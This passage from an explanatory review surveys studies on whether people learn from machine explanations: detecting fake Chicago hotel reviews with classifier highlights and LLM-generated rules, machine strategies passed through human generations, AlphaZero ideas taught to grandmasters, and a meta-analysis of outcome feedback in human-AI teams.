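*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) reports an experiment that reused the Chicago hotel reviews. One hundred Mechanical Turk workers judged ten reviews, took a tutorial of ten examples chosen by SP-LIME's selection method, and judged the original ten reviews again without help. They then judged them a third time with explanations but no predicted label.

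A quarter of the workers saw signed highlights from a linear SVM. The others saw explanations from a logistic regression model, which also adds up fixed weights but assigns them to patterns that can span several words. Two of the logistic regression displays presented the patterns as arguments that support or attack one another.

| Explanations | Before the tutorial | Alone afterwards | With explanations on screen |
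|---|---|---|---|
| SVM word weights | 56.8% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| Pattern weights | 56.4% | 56.8% | 65.6% |
| Patterns as arguments | 54.0% | 56.0% | 65.6% |
| Patterns as arguments, with expandable detail | 52.4% | 54.4% | 67.6% |

The tutorials made no measurable difference to how accurately people judged reviews on their own. Across all four groups, accuracy was 54.9 per cent before the tutorial and 54.6 per cent after it, then 66.1 per cent with explanations on the screen. Each group had 25 people, so a gain of three points, the amount SP-LIME examples had added in 2020, could easily have gone undetected in a single group, but the average over all 100 people did not rise either. The design may have limited improvement, because the form showed people their earlier answer to each review when they judged it again.

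The workers' comments also offer evidence on whether people reason from signed highlights or just count colours. One, who got eight of ten right with help, called a review deceptive "If it has more red than green." Others noticed the repeated city names, and one guessed that writers repeated "Chicago" so that search engines would find the review. But another worker, who scored nine out of ten, said frequent city names were a sign of a *truthful* review, so people who could see the explanations could evidently score well even while believing the opposite of the real pattern.

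### Rules proposed by language models

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Literature Meets Data*, a later project from Tan's group, used language models to write rules like the 2020 guidelines automatically. They call the rules hypotheses. Their main method combines labelled examples with published research:

1. A language model receives ten labelled examples and summaries of relevant papers, and proposes rules in plain sentences.
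2. The model applies each rule to labelled examples, and the program records how often the answers are right.
3. For each further example, the program tries the ten highest-scoring rules. If too many of them fail, the example goes into a pool of mistakes.
4. Once the pool holds ten examples, the model proposes new rules to account for them. It revises these rules six times, alternating between the mistakes and the paper summaries.
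5. The program keeps the 20 best rules and carries on until it has used all the training examples, 200 in these experiments.

The score of a rule h after t examples is

r(h) = accuracy of h + 0.5 · √(log t / n)

where n is the number of examples on which the program has tried the rule. The second term favours rules with few trials, which might be better than they look. With invented numbers, suppose that t is 100. A rule that is right on 60 per cent of 25 examples scores 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81. A rule that is right on 70 per cent of 100 examples scores 0.70 + 0.11, also 0.81, so the program treats the two as about equally promising.

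One of the resulting rules is that truthful reviews mention both good and bad aspects of a stay, as in "The location was fantastic, but the air conditioning was broken". Fake reviews are more often wholly positive or wholly negative. Liu and colleagues tested the rules on hotel reviews from other websites and cities. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, classified 55.5 per cent of the reviews correctly without any rules and 59.2 per cent with rules drawn only from papers. Rules drawn from labelled reviews raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent, and rules refined with both papers and labelled reviews raised it to 77.8 per cent.

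Liu and colleagues then tested the rules on 60 participants recruited through Prolific, an online research panel. Each participant judged 14 texts. One group had on screen the three rules whose removal had most reduced the language model's accuracy, and the other group had no rules.

| Task | No rules | Three rules on screen | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 57.14% | 64.58% | 7.44 points | 0.04 |
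| Stories written by AI | 58.86% | 73.05% | 14.19 points | 0.01 |

The gains, in percentage points, amount to about one more correct answer out of 14 for the reviews and two more for the stories. Participants reported using at least one rule in over 90 per cent of their judgements.

Participants could see the rules during the test, but this help was much less specific than highlights or a label. The rules were the same for every text, so participants had to decide for themselves whether a particular review was balanced or one-sided. The study does not show whether they would have remembered the rules afterwards, and it had no group with rules written by researchers. The 2020 guidelines had added 5.8 points even though people could no longer see them during the test, so there is little sign that the generated rules taught people more about hotel reviews. The larger gain on AI stories applies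 to text from GPT-4o-mini. One of the rules was that human writing is more conversational and less formal, but a newer model could easily be prompted to write that way.

A rule can also predict well for the wrong reason. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, criticise earlier methods because they check rules only by predictive accuracy. In their example from speeches in the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" seemed to identify Republicans, but it was associated with being in the majority party, and the effect reversed in other sessions. In their system, one language model proposes a hypothesis and another runs statistical tests that control for rival explanations. Data scientists who reviewed the output judged fewer than 5 per cent of its findings false, compared with 20 to 25 per cent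 for earlier methods. Sengupta and colleagues did not try to teach people the findings, but the same tests would be useful before putting a rule in a tutorial.

### Why "Chicago" predicts deception

In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) addressed the complaint that people could not see why the highlighted words mattered. They trained logistic regression classifiers on ten different portions of the Chicago reviews and kept the 30 words that were strongly predictive every time, 16 for genuine reviews and 14 for deceptive ones. They then gave the list to four language models and asked what writing habits might explain it.

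The answers were reduced to nine patterns. One, based on "location", "street", "river" and "Michigan", is that genuine reviews tend to give concrete geographic references. Another, based on "Chicago", "hotel" and "millennium", is that deceptive reviews tend to use generic terms and prominent place or brand names. Qu and colleagues add that a fake review often repeats the hotel's full name, including the city, to reinforce the brand. Lai and colleagues had instead attributed the mention of the city to a lack of more specific places to mention. The two explanations would lead a reader to look for different things, and neither study tested which is right.

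To check that the patterns were not invented, Qu and colleagues gave them to the same language models and asked the models to classify the reviews. Accuracy rose by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, it rose from 66.9 to 69.6 per cent. Haiku did worse with patterns it had proposed from general knowledge (59.9 per cent) or from 60 sample reviews (62.7 per cent) than with no patterns, so plausible advice can lower a language model's accuracy. The gain from the word-based patterns supports the set as a whole, but some of the nine could still be wrong.

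The test on other cities is more informative. Qu and colleagues trained three classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 240 genuine and 240 deceptive reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. The first classifier used single words. The second used nine scores, one for each pattern, based on a language model's estimate of how likely the review would be if someone had asked for a review with that pattern. The third used both. The last two columns below are calculated from the precision and recall that they report.

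| What the classifier used | Accuracy | F1 | Fakes caught, of 240 | Genuine reviews wrongly flagged, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 74.0% | 0.70 | 143 | 28 |
| Patterns | 71.7% | 0.75 | 206 | 102 |
| Words and patterns | 77.9% | 0.75 | 160 | 26 |

F1 combines the share of fake reviews that a classifier catches with the share of the reviews it flags that are fake. Qu and colleagues' conclusion that the patterns transfer better than the words holds only for F1. The patterns alone caught 63 more fakes than the words alone but wrongly flagged 74 more genuine reviews, so they got fewer reviews right overall. F1 can be high even when a classifier wrongly flags many genuine reviews. One that called every review deceptive would score 0.67 with an accuracy of 50 per cent. The combined classifier provides better evidence for the patterns, because it caught more fakes than the words alone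 and wrongly flagged slightly fewer genuine reviews.

Qu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reviews from the three other cities and found that city names were among the strongest signs of deception there too. "Fake reviews tend to name the city" is therefore a better lesson than "'Chicago' is suspicious". However, crowd workers had written these fake reviews as well, so the result does not show that the cue would work on fakes by professional writers or language models.

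Qu and colleagues then interviewed eight people who had judged eight Chicago reviews while seeing the classifier's predicted label. In one phase the participants saw only highlighted words, and in the other they saw each highlighted word with its pattern. The words alone confused all eight, as they had confused the students in the 2020 interviews, and the participants made up their own reasons. With the patterns, they began to talk about writing habits rather than single words. Most accepted some patterns and rejected others, depending on whether the patterns matched their own ideas about fake reviews. Qu and colleagues say that this supported "calibrated trust". The interviews show that people were selective, but not that they accepted the right predictions and rejected the wrong ones.

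A larger experiment by Qu, Arguello and Wang comes closer to answering the question left open in 2020. They recruited 220 people online to detect deceptive reviews without help from an algorithm. According to their summary, participants who received the conjectured patterns did significantly better than those who saw only the predictive words. This supports Lai and colleagues' recommendation that a tutorial should help people see why a word matters. However, this comparison between two kinds of explanation doesn't by itself show how much better either group did than people with no training.

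### Learning from machines in other tasks

A model can also tailor an explanation to the mistake a person is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary one-sided explanations with contrastive ones, which contrast the model's choice with the one a person would probably make. In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations led to significantly better independent decisions without reducing accuracy while the model was helping.

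People can sometimes learn from a machine without any explanation. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people played a game in which they made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and 400 points. Players could reach the 400-point links only after several losses. Accepting three early losses let them earn up to 2,650 points, compared with at most 2,000 if they avoided losses. People rarely discover this strategy, but a machine learning program found it after a few minutes of training.

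Brinkmann and colleagues divided the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Each player in later generations chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, based on average scores and without knowing who was a machine. They watched that player's moves on four networks, copied them, tried each network themselves and received feedback. They then solved four new networks alone, and the next generation learned from those solutions.

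Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations found the best strategy independently. In all 15 populations with machines, someone in the generation after the machines learned it, and in nine of them people were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines were gone. Players in that last generation earned about 229 points more per network than those in the all-human populations. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in each generation after the machines could also describe the strategy in writing, although nobody had explained it to them and their descriptions were not passed on.

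This is much stronger evidence of learning than anything from the hotel reviews, but the game was designed to make learning possible. The strategy it teaches can be stated in one sentence, and players can see immediately from their score whether it works. In pilot experiments, strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too hard for people to learn and pass on. A hotel review, by contrast, has dozens of weak clues, and a reader who applies one correctly will still often be wrong.

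Chess is one of the harder cases. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, for ideas that human players did not already have. They represented each idea as a direction in the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network, and looked for the sparsest direction that fitted the program's choice of one plan over another. They kept an idea only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if another AI system could learn and use it. Finally, they collected positions that illustrated each idea.

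Four top grandmasters studied these positions together with AlphaZero's moves. In one, most players would capture a pawn with the rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After the lesson, all four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves on their own than they had before. The study compared only the same four players before and after, so practice with this type of puzzle may explain some of the improvement. The grandmasters also had no written explanation of what an idea meant. Schut and colleagues relied on the players' skill at working it out from examples, which most people in the hotel-review studies could not do.

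### Explanations and outcome feedback

The 2020 experiments did not show how much of the tutorials' effect came from outcome feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 earlier studies of people working with AI to look for the effect of feedback. Only ten had any conditions with outcome feedback. Studies typically had one session and no practice, and the median number of trials was 30.

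Their measure, Hedges' g, compares the joint result with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and expresses the difference in standard deviations. A positive value means the combination beat both.

| Conditions in which people saw explanations | Number of results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

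When people saw explanations but got no feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better partner alone. When people got both, the estimate was positive, but its interval included zero. The estimated difference between these two conditions was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback made a difference when people saw no explanations.

Berger and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the comparison is between studies that also differ in their tasks, models and participants. Researchers who give feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. When Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding other study characteristics one at a time, the direction of the effect stayed the same, but this cannot rule out the influence of differences that nobody recorded.

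The results also come from people who still had the AI's help. Feedback may teach people how the task works or only when to follow the AI, and either would raise their joint score with the AI. In three studies with data on every trial, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. People can learn this without getting better at doing the task alone.
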